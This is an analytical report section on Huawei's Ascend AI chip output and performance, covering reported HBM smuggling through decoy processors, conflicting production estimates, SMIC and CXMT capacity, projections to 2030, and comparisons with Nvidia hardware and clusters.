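### Decoy processors in 2026

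In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a very similar method, this time based on interviews with people who said they took part in the trade. It also drew on interviews with Huawei customers and others who knew the company's supply chain.

According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), which summarises the report, one smuggler runs a firm that designs processors too weak for data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors, and the packages travel to Hong Kong under the export code for processors. Couriers and commuters then take them across the border in luggage and car boots. Workshops on the mainland heat the packages and lift off the memory, but many of the memory stacks crack or warp.

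The stricter checks on foundry customers would probably not stop this. They should help TSMC catch a designer who passes off a powerful AI chip as a weaker one, as happened with Sophgo, but a decoy chip really is weak, and smugglers want it only for the memory beside it.

Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If this is accurate, Huawei is shifting some of the cost and legal risk of smuggling to its customers. Samsung and SK Hynix again said they comply with export rules.

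The amount of memory that gets through this way is unknown. Stan quotes the technology site TechRadar, which criticized the report for relying heavily on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The method is credible because it uses a gap in the December 2024 rule, but the trade may still be small.

Prices suggest that smugglers are bringing in far less than Chinese companies want. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E, a newer type of memory, had gone from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a 960DT needs at least four stacks, as a 950DT does, its memory alone would cost at least $16,000. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for an entire 950DT. But a worldwide shortage of HBM accounts for part of the increase, so the price is an imperfect measure of how well the controls work.

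### How many Ascends Huawei made in 2025

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by at least a factor of four.

| Source | Published | Ascends in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, head of BIS | June 2025 | at most 200,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | December 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 |

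The two highest estimates both rely on the same count of 13 million memory stacks, so they are not fully independent. McGuire also says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but the firm's own figure is 805,000. McGuire may have used a forecast for the wrong year. Patel and colleagues give a range of 250,000 to 300,000 for the number of 910Cs that CXMT's memory could support in 2026.

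Kessler gave the official figure to a House subcommittee on 12 June 2025. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes the assessment that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" Ascend chips. Kessler also said Huawei would deliver most or all of them within China and warned lawmakers against "a false sense of security". Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) restated this upper limit as Huawei being able to make just 200,000 chips.

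Kessler's phrase "production capacity" could mean the number of chips Huawei could make from Chinese dies, or the number it could finish using dies from all sources. If the figure covers only Chinese dies, it may be compatible with a total of 800,000. SMIC would have supplied the dies for up to 200,000 chips, and the TSMC stockpile would have supplied the rest.

The numbers fit this reading fairly well. About 200,000 910Cs would take half a million good dies, allowing for packaging losses. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have had to use about 13 percent of its 7-nanometre output for Ascends. Patel and colleagues say SMIC used only a relatively small share for them, because small phone chips made better business sense. The TSMC stockpile would still have held around 2 million dies at the start of 2025, easily enough for the other 600,000 chips.

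Officials are also unlikely to have forgotten about the Taiwanese dies. Three months earlier, CSIS had published government officials' statement that Huawei had more than 2 million of them, enough for 750,000 910Cs even if a quarter of the packages failed. An official who knew this and still expected a total of 200,000 must have thought that something else would limit Huawei's production, such as a shortage of memory or packaging capacity.

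There are reasons to doubt this interpretation, though. Kessler also said where Huawei would deliver the chips, which sounds more like a count of finished products. Patel and colleagues rejected the 200,000 figure instead of treating it as a count of something different. They argued that SMIC could make far more dies by giving Ascends a little more of its capacity, although much of the increase they described was still to come in 2026.

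By December 2025, when the administration decided to allow H200 sales, it was using much higher estimates, according to a Bloomberg story quoted by the House Select Committee on China. These estimates said Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, which would be at least a tenfold increase in a year. Neither the low figure nor the high one is a neutral estimate, because the first helped show that export controls were working and the second helped justify loosening them.

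A total near 800,000 finished chips is more plausible than 200,000, because Huawei had enough foreign dies and memory to make that many, and demand for them was strong. The 805,000 chips come to about 560,000 H100e if a 910B has half the computing power of a 910C, while 200,000 910Cs come to about 150,000. If Huawei made only 200,000 Ascends in 2025, ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e of computing power inside China would be about 400,000 too high.

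## What Huawei can make from Chinese parts

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The whole increase comes from chips that use slower memory, which Chinese suppliers can make in volume. Only about 240,000 of the chips will have HBM made in China. SMIC can supply far more logic dies than Huawei can find HBM for, so when the stock of foreign HBM runs out, Huawei's output of its better chips will depend mainly on how fast CXMT expands.

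### How SMIC prints circuits without EUV

Chip factories print circuits by projecting light from a patterned mask onto a wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. For its most advanced chips, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5-nanometre light. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC relies on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193-nanometre light. A DUV machine can't print the densest layers of a 7-nanometre-class chip in one exposure, so SMIC has to split each of those layers into several patterns and print them one after another, a technique called multipatterning.

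Finer circuits require more patterns, and each extra one takes machine time and has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. This raises costs, slows production and creates more chances for defects. Epoch AI doubts that SMIC will get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade, because China's own advanced lithography machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should fit only about 20 percent more transistors into a given area than the current N+3.

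Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that designing chips was not a problem but that domestic manufacturing still held the company back, according to 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026). A year earlier, Xu had described the goal as meeting demand with the processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland", Verdict reported.

### Why Huawei shrank the 950's dies

Smaller dies let Huawei get much more out of each SMIC wafer. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e^(−DA), where D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. CSIS's industry source put SMIC's yield at 16 good dies out of 80, which implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre for dies the size of the 910C's. The same defect rate gives the following results for the two chips.

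| | 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies on a wafer | 80 | about 143 |
| Share without defects | 20% | 38% |
| Good dies per wafer | 16 | about 54 |
| Chips per wafer, before packaging losses | 8 | 27 |
| Computing power per wafer | 6 H100e | 14 H100e |

Each 950 is about a third slower than a 910C, but a wafer of 950 dies provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910C dies. Most of the gain comes from yield, since a defect ruins a die of 400 square millimetres instead of 665.

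The exact figures are uncertain because the CSIS source spoke in early 2025, and the 950's dies come from the N+3 process, which may have a different defect rate. Epoch AI uses a similar rate in an example in which 70 percent of small phone dies work but only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Epoch AI assumed the 70 percent, so the example does little to confirm the CSIS figure.

### SMIC's capacity

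Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these estimates conservative. Earlier in 2025, CSIS had estimated the capacity of the 7-nanometre line at about 20,000 wafers a month.

Either figure would be enough for Huawei's 2026 production. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 4,100 wafers a month, if each wafer has 54 good dies and 80 percent of packages work. The 430,000 910Cs would need another 5,600 if SMIC made all their dies, and fewer if Huawei still has some from TSMC. The total, roughly 10,000 wafers a month, is a sixth of the 60,000 forecast for 2026 and half of CSIS's 20,000. This supports the view of Patel and colleagues that SMIC is no longer the bottleneck.

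They overstate output once, writing that 20,000 wafers a month are enough for "millions" of Ascend dies per month. At 80 dies per wafer, the maximum would be 1.6 million a month even if every die worked. At CSIS's yield, 20,000 wafers a month would produce about 3.8 million good dies a year, so they probably meant millions per year.

Huawei's AI chips also compete for SMIC's wafers with other products, including Huawei's own phone chips and the AI chips of Cambricon, a Chinese rival. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC still makes the processors for phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi, which leaves SMIC with more capacity for AI chips. If TSMC's reported pause in shipments to Chinese designers spreads to phone processors, SMIC could have less capacity for AI chips.

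Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that factories they believe are Huawei's could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. Epoch AI still assumes SMIC will make the logic dies for the 950 and 960, so these factories probably contribute little to AI chips so far.

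### Stockpiled chipmaking tools

Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled machines as well as chips and components. They could do this partly because the United States and its allies rarely tighten their rules at the same time. Washington usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment controls because those countries have their own. But Patel and colleagues found that matching Japanese and Dutch rules often came six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies could order years' worth of equipment, and many key suppliers came to earn well over 40 percent of their revenue in China.

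The rules also left some capable machines legal to sell to China. The Dutch company ASML could still ship its NXT:1980 there, including to some SMIC sites, even though this DUV machine can make 7-nanometre-class logic. Japan and the Netherlands had no matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted tool could reach China through another country.

CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the US to add it to the Entity List. The US had not done so as of September 2025, and Patel and colleagues thought CXMT was still buying equipment for HBM.

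A stockpile of machines lasts much longer than a stockpile of memory, because a machine can produce wafers for years if its owner can get spare parts and service. Export controls on tools therefore take longer to reduce output than controls on components. Huawei is trying to replace foreign tools through SiCarrier, a toolmaker it set up to copy them. SiCarrier had raised $2.8 billion by September 2025. Its machines need specialised parts too, and the Trump administration has proposed controlling those. Patel and colleagues supported the proposal but warned that suppliers in countries without such controls, like Switzerland, could keep selling the parts.

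Stockpiling can be hard to distinguish from ordinary expansion. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for bonding dies together, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. US controls do not cover these machines, so Chinese buyers may have needed them for new production lines, or they may have stockpiled them because they expected the controls to expand.

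### CXMT's move into high-bandwidth memory

CXMT already makes a lot of ordinary memory. In September 2025 it could process just over 250,000 wafers a month, and Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of that capacity. But CXMT hadn't yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary production lines to HBM.

To turn memory wafers into HBM, a manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through the silicon, fills them with copper, grinds the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres, cuts it into dies and bonds the dies into a stack. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer has a 98 percent chance of success, for example, 85 percent of eight-layer stacks work but only 78 percent of twelve-layer ones do. Epoch AI thinks CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

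Export controls cover only some of these steps. Epoch AI lists the machines that fill the holes as controlled, but only some of the machines that etch them. The American company Lam Research cannot freely sell its etching tools to China, but Japan's Tokyo Electron can. Grinding machines face few restrictions. The newest Korean machines for bonding HBM3 are off limits, but Patel and colleagues write that CXMT can run older ones more slowly without much extra cost. CXMT can also pass some steps to Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu, so controls on CXMT alone would not cover those steps.

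Epoch AI bases its forecast on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM.

| End of year | HBM wafers per month | Share of CXMT's memory wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | not given |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% |

These are year-end rates, and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it. Chips completed in 2026 therefore contain memory from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT's output rises steadily between the year-end figures, it will start about 100,000 wafers in that period, compared with 360,000 in twelve months at 30,000 a month. Epoch AI says the two timing adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

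The estimate is very sensitive to delays. If the five months became eight, about a third fewer wafers would be available for 2026 chips.

### The production mix in 2026

Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 output into four groups by memory type. The H100e figures below use Epoch's values of about 0.5 for an Ascend 950 and 0.77 for a 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower, non-HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
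| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or saved through smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own estimate of Huawei's total production is 880,000 H100e. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100e in the same year, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. At the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, the figure rises to 6 percent.

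Chips that use foreign memory make up a third of the units in this mix but more than 40 percent of the computing power. Without them, Huawei would make 990,000 chips, equal to about 500,000 H100e, or roughly 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI took the number of 950PRs from a Tom's Hardware report of Huawei's plans. It calculated the other three groups from estimates of memory supply, and the 80,000 chips that use smuggled HBM are the most speculative. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match gives some support to Epoch AI's total, but both news reports describe plans, and half of the total comes directly from the Tom's Hardware report.

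It is also unclear what memory the 950PR contains. Huawei announced the chip with HBM of its own design, according to Li's *Huawei Ascend 950 to feature in-house HBM in 2026* and TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, but says CXMT may have made a custom hybrid for Huawei.

The quantities support Epoch AI's view that the 950PR's memory is not true HBM. At 128 gigabytes each, 750,000 950PRs need 96 million gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI assumes that the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM will ship in a smaller, 96-gigabyte version, so they need 23 million gigabytes. If the 950PR also used true HBM, Chinese factories would have to make about five times as much HBM as Epoch AI estimates.

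### The forecast of September 2025

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026. They thought China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They wrote that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends without more foreign memory.

Their forecast for Chinese memory looks close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips, and only slightly high when compared by memory capacity. Capacity is the fairer comparison because the two use different chips, and a 910C needs eight stacks of memory while a 950DT needs only four larger ones. The forecast implies 32 to 38 million gigabytes. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips contain 23 million, and adding the share of Chinese HBM that it assigns to other companies raises this to about 30 million.

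This is a weak test, though, because Epoch AI's figure is also an estimate and relies on newer wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis, the firm that published the original forecast. Nobody has published a count of the HBM stacks CXMT made in 2026.

The forecast for total output was much less accurate. Epoch AI's total is at least five times as high, mainly because Huawei put slower memory into half of its chips. Patel and colleagues had dismissed this option, arguing that such memory was unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei partly avoided this problem by selling the 950PR for prefill, which needs less bandwidth. Patel and colleagues also expected the old stockpile to run out sooner than Epoch AI does.

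Their forecast of a decline is more plausible for chips with HBM. Huawei made about 805,000 Ascends in 2025, all with HBM, and Epoch AI expects 750,000 in 2026, a fall of 7 percent even with some foreign memory still available. Once that memory runs out, the decline could be much steeper until CXMT catches up.

Patel and colleagues also estimated that, with unlimited HBM, Huawei would have made about 1.2 million chips in 2025 and would make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Five million 910Cs equal about 3.9 million H100e. That is more than four times what Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026, but about a sixth of Nvidia's output.

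The figure of 5 million is best read as an upper limit. At CSIS's yield and with 80 percent of packages working, making that many 910Cs would take about 65,000 wafers a month, more than the total advanced capacity Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have. SMIC would have to improve its yield considerably and give most of its advanced production to Huawei. The chips would also need at least 40 million stacks of HBM, three times the entire foreign stockpile, during a global shortage. Still, the estimate suggests that relaxing the HBM controls could raise Huawei's production several times over.

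### Huawei's supply shortage

At the Huawei Connect conference on 17 September 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu told journalists that the company could not make enough chips to meet demand even within China. He said that sales depended more on how much Huawei could supply than on how hard it pushed AI developers to buy, according to the transcript in 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, called this a "candid admission".

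Although companies sometimes like to describe a product as sold out, Huawei has little to gain from telling Chinese developers that they can't rely on getting enough Ascends. It is also turning away business abroad, where Xu said only a few customers would receive chips, in limited numbers.

Xu blamed an industry-wide shortage, mentioning the high prices of memory and of the optical modules that connect chips. Xu expected supply to catch up with demand worldwide in about 2029 and perhaps later in China. 虎嗅网 was more optimistic about the near term and expected the shortage to ease once Huawei's new chips shipped in volume at the end of the year.

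Xu said that systems built with the 950DT were still in testing and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That timing casts doubt on the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. If all 320,000 slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 1.2 million chips, or about 720,000 H100e, which is 3 percent of Nvidia's output.

The delay may be shorter than that, because Huawei can make chips some time before it delivers complete systems. 芯智讯 reported that a cluster designed for 256,000 cards was already being installed and tested. David Wang, another rotating chairman, said in the conference keynote that day that large computing systems built with the Ascend 950 were already in commercial use at scale, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). Wang may have meant systems with the 950PR, which reached the market first.

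At the conference, Huawei also said it had deployed more than 1,000 of its 384-chip 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). These systems contain at least 384,000 910Cs, which provides a rough check on earlier production. The figure leaves out any 910Cs in ordinary servers, so it is consistent with the estimate of 653,000 for 2025 alone. It would also be consistent with Kessler's limit of 200,000 Ascends for that year if Huawei had made most of the rest in 2026.

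Despite the shortage, Huawei is bringing its next chips forward. Its September 2025 roadmap listed the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, but in the keynote Wang said the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third. Huawei plans to follow them with the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

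A faster roadmap does not increase the supply of memory. Wang described a 960 system with 4,096 chips and up to a petabyte of HBM, or about 250 gigabytes per chip. The Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs would be enough for only about 90,000 of these chips, which would provide roughly 90,000 H100e. That is about a quarter less than the 950DTs would provide, because each 960 has about twice the arithmetic speed of a 950DT but more than two and a half times the memory. This may help explain why Huawei has reportedly asked customers to find Korean memory for the 960DT.

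### Projections for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI expects that if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would grow to about 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's. The projection assumes that CXMT expands as SemiAnalysis expects. It also assumes that Huawei gets 65 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2028, down from 75 percent in 2026, because other Chinese chip designers will want more. Huawei is also assumed to get everything made by XMC, a manufacturer with a tenth of CXMT's output.

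Epoch AI divides Nvidia's lead into the amount of usable HBM each company gets and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined lead | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The values in the first row fall because CXMT makes much more HBM and wastes less of it. Those in the second row rise because Nvidia's chips gain speed faster than Huawei's. The second row is also less certain, since Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory its 2028 chip, the Rubin Ultra, will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, while reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. Huawei's output would reach about 3 percent of Nvidia's in 2028, measured by memory bandwidth.

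The 1 percent figure is a poor measure of how much Huawei can make from Chinese parts because it leaves out chips like the 950PR. In 2026 the 950PR provides about three times as much arithmetic as the chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that the company would keep using slower memory, but Huawei has since announced a separate 960PR. If this chip also avoids HBM, Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 could be well above the projection.

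Smuggled HBM could also raise Huawei's output. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would then reach about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible and uses the case to show that smuggling would not close the gap with Nvidia.

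The 2030 projection is much rougher. Epoch AI assumes that by the end of that year Chinese companies will start 2 million memory wafers a month, 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times the HBM capacity it expects at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Epoch AI calls the wafer figure optimistic. Another estimate is 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce Huawei's output to between 8 and 13 million H100e a year if everything else stayed the same. Epoch AI also guessed the speed and memory of the Ascend 980, because Huawei has not published its specifications.

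By then logic dies could become the bottleneck again. At the yield in the earlier table, with 20 percent denser circuits and 80 percent of packages working, making 12 to 18 million H100e would take about 75,000 to 115,000 wafers a month. SMIC's forecast capacity for all its advanced products in 2027 is 80,000 wafers a month. Better yields or more efficient designs would reduce the wafers Huawei needs, but SMIC would probably still have to expand a good deal to make enough logic dies for that much memory.

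## How Huawei's chips and clusters perform

Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about a seventh of the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300 but half its memory bandwidth, so it competes much better at running AI models than at training them. Huawei makes up for some of the weakness by linking hundreds or thousands of chips, which uses more electricity and makes the system less reliable. DeepSeek now serves one of its models to the public on Ascend chips, but there is no good evidence that it has trained a leading model on them from scratch.

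### The chips compared

AI chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. DeepSeek trains its models mostly with 8-bit numbers (FP8), and the newest chips can also run models with 4-bit numbers (FP4). The table gives the chips' peak speeds, as stated by their makers, in trillions of operations per second. A dash means the chip has no FP4 mode.

| Chip | 8-bit speed | FP4 speed | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
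|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 5,000 | 13,500 | 288 | 8 |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | – | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4 |

The 910C can't calculate in FP8, so its figure is for 8-bit integers. Cunningham (2026) writes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that DeepSeek has run its models on 910Cs by converting the models to integers.

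In FP4, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as either version of the 950, partly because it has roughly twice as much logic silicon. Epoch AI also points to denser transistors, clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units. At 8 bits, the B300 is only about five times as fast, because Nvidia has favoured FP4. The B300 runs FP4 about 2.7 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, while the 950 runs it twice as fast.

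Nvidia's chip has twice the bandwidth of the 950DT because it uses eight stacks of HBM rather than four. Each stack supplies about one terabyte per second in both chips. Huawei's weaker manufacturing process directly limits its logic dies, but Huawei can get competitive bandwidth from any good memory it can obtain.

Chips with different ratios of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth suit different work. At 4 bits, the B300 can do about 1,700 operations for every byte it fetches from memory, the 950PR 1,250 and the 950DT 500. The B300 can therefore make full use of its extra arithmetic capacity in prefill, but much of it would go unused in decode, so the 950DT's lower capacity matters less there. Training is the hardest task for Huawei because it needs both fast arithmetic and constant communication between chips.

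Cunningham, modeling complete systems, similarly estimates that a GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in large racks, has 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference output of a 950DT and 8 to 10 times its training output. The training ratio is higher than the fivefold gap in 8-bit arithmetic because it also accounts for communication delays and failures. These are calculations from specifications and a few reported results, and nobody has published a direct training comparison.

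The gap between Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, though the 950DT price is a guess. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar.

Many 950s may also fall short of the table's figures. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found variants with different core counts, cache sizes and amounts of memory. Chipmakers commonly sell partly defective dies as slower models, but Huawei also sorts its memory this way and pairs weaker memory with weaker logic. Some variants may exist only for testing. If Huawei sells many of the others, estimates that count every 950 at full speed are too high.

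### Linking chips into supernodes

Huawei calls a group of chips connected by one very fast network a supernode. Its first, the CloudMatrix 384, uses 910Cs, and the Atlas 950 uses 950DTs. Nvidia's closest equivalent is the NVL72 rack, shown here with B300s. Each total is the specification of one chip multiplied by the number of chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 | NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 8,192 | 72 |
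| Arithmetic (H100e) | about 300 | about 4,000 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,200 | 33,000 | 580 |
| Network speed per chip, each way (terabytes per second) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Full speed between any two chips | yes | no | yes |

The CloudMatrix 384 has about 1.6 times the computing power of an NVL72 and twice the memory bandwidth, but it uses more than five times as many chips. It fills 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical links between them. Every chip can send data to any other at full speed, so software can treat the system almost as a single machine.

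Huawei could not maintain this with 8,192 chips. The Atlas 950 connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods through a further layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Each chip can send 1 terabyte per second into the network, but Huawei has not published how much gets through when the whole system is busy. Nvidia could presumably build a similar network, but its chips are fast enough that it has less need to.

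快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026) repeats Huawei's claim that the Atlas 950 trains models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system. The Atlas 950 has 21 times as many chips but only about 14 times the 8-bit computing power, so the claim is plausible if its native FP8 support makes training more efficient.

Large supernodes work best with mixture-of-experts models, which most leading Chinese developers now build. Such a model consists of many specialised parts, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. If the experts are on separate chips, each chip has fewer parameters to read from memory, but the chips must constantly exchange small messages. According to Huawei, 96 percent of these messages are two bytes long. How quickly each message arrives matters more than how much data the links can carry, which helps Huawei.

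The best measurements of the CloudMatrix 384 come from Huawei itself. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Huawei wrote with the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, reports tests of DeepSeek's R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers split the supernode's chips into separate pools for prefill and decode, so that each pool could be sized for its own work. For decode, they placed one expert on each of 320 dies.

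With prompts of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), each chip processed 6,688 tokens per second in prefill. In decode, it produced 1,943 tokens per second while keeping each user's wait for the next token below 50 milliseconds. When Zuo and colleagues tightened that limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second because the chip had to handle fewer users at once and so did less work each time it read the model from memory.

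Zuo and colleagues report higher efficiency for the 910C than published results show for Nvidia's H100 and H800. But they measure efficiency as tokens per second divided by peak arithmetic speed, and the 910C's peak is about a quarter lower. An H100 could produce 30 percent more tokens than a 910C and still look slightly less efficient. The measure particularly favors the 910C in decode, where bandwidth matters more and the two chips have nearly the same bandwidth. The results show that Huawei's engineers could use the hardware well in mid-2025, at least with a model they had tuned carefully.

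### Power and reliability

Cunningham estimates that 42 supernodes of 910Cs draw about 23 megawatts, or roughly 550 kilowatts each, which comes to 1.9 kilowatts per H100e. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at 2.17 kilowatts including its share of the data centre's own consumption, or about 0.9 kilowatts per H100e. The 910C therefore needs at least twice as much power as the B200 for the same arithmetic.

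Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about a third as much energy per token as the 910C, roughly the same as a GB300. 快科技 claimed in a July headline that the 950DT outperforms the B300, but the article describes a calculation of tokens per watt that an overseas internet user made from the published specifications. No one has published measurements of both chips' energy use on the same task.

Using more chips also means more failures. If each chip fails once every five years on average, one of the 8,192 chips in an Atlas 950 would fail about every five hours. About 1,600 B300s would match its 8-bit computing speed, and at the same failure rate, one of them would fail about every 27 hours. During training, a failure can force engineers to restart the run from its last saved state. Cables, switches and optical modules also fail.

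Huawei plans to use fewer optical modules in its next supernode, which will have 4,096 Ascend 960s. It would put optical components close to the chips, with 5,500 of the new units replacing 40,000 conventional modules. TechNode reports that this should save more than 550 kilowatts and bring availability to 99.8 percent, or about 18 hours of downtime a year. These are design figures for a system customers can't yet buy. Huawei has also claimed a 70 percent cut in daily training failures on its existing systems, but Cunningham points out that it never gave the baseline.

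### CANN and training on Ascend

Software can matter as much as the chip. Epoch AI cites tests of a GB300 rack in which changing only the program that serves the model raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. Nvidia's CUDA has an advantage because leading developers have spent years finding its bottlenecks and getting them fixed. Huawei first released its counterpart, CANN, in 2018, and far fewer people have worked with it. In September 2026, David Wang said the Ascend platform had 5,270 monthly active developers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

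Older Ascends were also awkward to program. They apply one instruction to a long row of data at a time, which saves silicon but doesn't match the way CUDA programs are written. The 950 adds circuits for CUDA's approach, in which many small threads run side by side. Huawei used scarce die area for these circuits even while shrinking the die.

The best-known failure to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips is DeepSeek's R2. According to news reports, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek never released a model under that name. Bloomberg's sources later said separately that DeepSeek had tried to train earlier models on Huawei chips and still relied on Nvidia for training, which makes the R2 account more credible.

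Reuters reported that Ascends were used for some of the training of V4, which DeepSeek released in preview on 24 April 2026. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said which stage of training used them, and Cunningham concludes that no public evidence shows that they were used for pre-training. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, uses the most arithmetic and puts the most strain on the network. Post-training then improves the model, often by having it generate many answers and rewarding the good ones, so much of the work is inference.

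According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team has since post-trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of a DeepSeek model on 1,000 910Cs (James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training is harder than inference because the chips have to calculate changes to the model and keep them synchronised, but it is still a much smaller job than pre-training.

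The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training comes from Meituan, a delivery company that says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. LongCat 2.0 is another model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of which are active for each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so training on Meituan's 35 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 chips of the 910B's class would need about 33 days to do this.

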